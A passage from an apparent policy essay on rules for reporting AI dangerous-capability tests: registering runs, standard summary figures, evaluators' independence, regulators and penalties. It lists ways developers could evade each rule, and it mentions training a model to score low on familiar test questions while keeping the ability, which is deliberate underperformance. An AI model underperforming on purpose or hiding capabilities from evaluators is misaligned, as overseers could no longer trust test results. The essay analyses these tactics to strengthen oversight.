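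A developer could evade the rule by calling a run with an unwelcome result "debugging", so the duty to report should cover any score on a dangerous capability test, whatever the run is called. It would also help if someone other than the developer kept the list of runs. Outsiders were able to count Meta's private versions because the tests took place on another organisation's website, and an evaluator that hosted a biology test could count runs in the same way. Keeping the list should take little work, since software can log runs automatically. Rivals might learn about unreleased models from the list, but the public version could omit the models' names.

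With advance registration, the developer adds a plan to the list, stating how many runs it will do, with what tools, and which score would change its mind. This would prevent the choice in the five-run example and stop a developer from rerunning the test until it got a score it liked. The best evidence for registration is the drop in successful heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin found, though registration may explain only part of that drop.

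Medicine also shows how researchers can get around registration by changing the outcomes they report. A review of 27 studies found that in a median of 31% of trials, the main outcome reported differed from the one planned, according to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*. Researchers are allowed to change their plans if they disclose the changes, but in the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, they declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they had added. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. If each test in a system card took as long, one person could check a dozen in about two working weeks at most, which is feasible if checking is part of their job.

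AI developers could register a plan after an unreported trial run, write one so vague that any score would fit it, or revise it later. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without publishing a log of the changes, so a plan needs a date and a permanent public copy. The main drawback of registration is that developers lose flexibility. Reed and colleagues try to limit this by asking developers to register only an indicative set of evidence that would signal a substantial rise in risk, without binding themselves to a fixed threshold. This is a sensible compromise for new tests, but developers have little reason not to commit to a specific threshold for an old multiple-choice exam.

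The behavior of Wall Street banks is good evidence for requiring standard summary figures. Banks hurried to change their ratings just before they had to publish their percentages of buys, holds and sells. An AI developer has too few tests for percentages to mean much, so it would do better to publish the same few figures for every test: the number of runs, the average and highest scores, the scores with and without safeguards, and the score of human experts. Readers could then see when a developer had replaced an unflattering comparison with a flattering one.

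The banks also showed how to evade such figures, by changing their rating scales at the same time. A developer could do something similar by replacing a test as soon as its model did alarmingly well. Banning replacements would be a mistake because tests become less useful over time, but the developer could run the old and new versions on the same model before dropping the old one. This would take some computing time. A more serious drawback of publishing figures is that a developer might train a model to score low on the familiar questions while keeping the underlying ability.

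### Conflicts, redactions and abandoned assessments

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the weakest of the ten rules, at least for developers' own tests. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, and readers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is more useful for outside evaluators, because their ties aren't obvious and reports often omit them. Only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined described the evaluators' background.

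*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put California's law into practice, is a good example of how to disclose contributors' job moves. According to its notes, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives developers' confidential reports. These moves show readers how small the field is, though not whether anyone's advice was biased. An evaluator could comply with a rule requiring such disclosure and still leave out a job they were hoping for, but the rule takes so little effort to follow that it is worth having anyway.

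California already requires redaction statements. METR's work on Anthropic shows why they are useful, since METR could warn readers that much of the best evidence was missing. A developer can evade the rule by writing "commercially sensitive" next to every gap, so a statement is much more informative if it comes from an evaluator who has read the full text. Writing one takes little effort, though a precise description can sometimes reveal the redacted information.

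American brokers must publish a final report when they drop a stock, and a similar rule for AI would require notice when an assessment is abandoned. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which the developer could block the findings but the evaluator would still disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Any company could leave METR's four-company pilot silently, which this version would have prevented.

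Developers could avoid a rule that makes them report abandoned reviews by not starting any. They may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results, and the rule would make them even more cautious. A company that stopped a review for an innocent reason would also look as if it were hiding bad results. Letting it publish a short explanation would help a little, but a regular schedule of reviews would help more, because the developer would no longer decide when to begin.

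### Who tests, and who may publish

Of the ten rules, limits on pay and contact have the strongest evidence, which comes from the Global Settlement and the JOBS Act, although fines may explain part of the settlement's effect. These limits are also the only rule that directly changes testers' incentive to try hard, so they do the most to improve elicitation.

Under the rule, a developer's own testers would get no launch bonus and would not report to the executive in charge of the launch, and that executive's staff could not rewrite their report. Someone must still check the report for hazardous information, but that person could mark passages for removal and leave the wording to the testers. Informal pressure would remain, since testers who want a promotion can guess what would please their boss. The rule could also drive away many good testers. Many star analysts left investment banks after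 the reforms, and a good AI tester may easily find a better-paid job building models at the same company.

No comparable measurements support evaluators' right to publish. The argument for it rests on individual cases, such as METR's discovery of a miscounted survey answer and its complaint about Anthropic's "factor of 2". These cases show that outsiders can correct the record, but not how often they would.

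A developer can undermine the right to publish by choosing a friendly evaluator or showing it very little. It can also prepare for a visit by tidying up its documents and coaching its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest unannounced inspections, which food and drug regulators already use, although a developer might need time to arrange secure access. Continuous access would make preparation harder.

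Outside assessments can also be expensive. The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in grew from two planned days on site to six, and using AI models to help read some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000. That sum would be minor for a large developer but not for a non-profit. Staff may also write less down, because a court can sometimes demand documents that a company has shared with outsiders.

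### Regulators and penalties

Giving full results to a regulator and a summary to the public deals best with hazardous and commercially sensitive material. This fits Ding's model, which supports confidential warnings over public ones. The European code largely works this way, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

Somebody has to compare the full results with the summary, because a regulator that only stores the reports would add very little. The regulator wouldn't have to read everything. If a developer has misdescribed 12 of its 120 results, an official who checks 20 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 12. A developer could still overwhelm the official with irrelevant files, or leave bad results out of the full version too, which is why the list of runs matters. The main costs are skilled staff and good security. California's law relies on government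 checks of what companies disclose, but *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Penalties are weaker deterrents when regulators are unlikely to impose them. American law lets the FDA fine a sponsor $14,724 a day for each study with missing results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. That is about $5.4 million a year. But by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and just eight formal ones since 2021. It also rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish the preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

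It isn't clear how many missing trial results companies hid on purpose. The FDA says companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law blog, attribute most cases to missed deadlines and staff turnover. If both explanations are partly right, a regulator should begin with a public reminder and a short deadline, then fine anyone who misses the deadline.

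For AI, developers should be fined for unlisted runs or false statements, but never for bad scores, because that would punish honest testing. The fine also has to be large enough to deter them. A 10% chance of paying California's maximum of $1 million costs a developer $100,000 on average, a quarter of the AI bill for the OpenAI investigation. Developers can reduce even that risk by promising less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. Another option, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to require audits of any company that sells advanced AI to the government, but this would put pressure only on developers that want those contracts.

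### Rules that need each other

Several of these rules would do little alone. If developers don't have to list their runs, they can register a plan for only the one test they expect to pass, and checking that list requires someone who can inspect the computer logs. An evaluator's right to publish would not help much if the developer could quietly cancel the assessment, and even a rule requiring notice of cancellation would do little if the developer could avoid outside reviews altogether.

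Complete publication and independent testing also have to be combined, because neither is enough alone. With only complete publication, readers get an accurate average of weak tests, as in the five-run example. With only independent testing, a developer could hire three honest evaluators and publish just the most reassuring report. Together, the two rules would cover most of the four points of selection, but they would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

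A rule that requires developers to publish their results also needs to require them to run tests. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that must reveal whatever it finds has less reason to look. A regulator could require a minimum set of tests and have outsiders decide how much effort should go into each one. The regulator would have to update the set often, and some developers would do only the minimum. But the requirement would at least remove the advantage a developer gets from avoiding bad results by running no tests.

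Regulators could also introduce the rules in a way that shows which of them work. Wall Street's reforms took effect at nearly the same time, so economists still can't separate their effects. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but comparing the states would reveal little because the same few developers operate in all of them. A regulator could instead phase in a rule test by test, such as by requiring registration for a random half of the standard tests in the first year. If scores rose more on the registered half, that would be good evidence that developers had been choosing which results to report.
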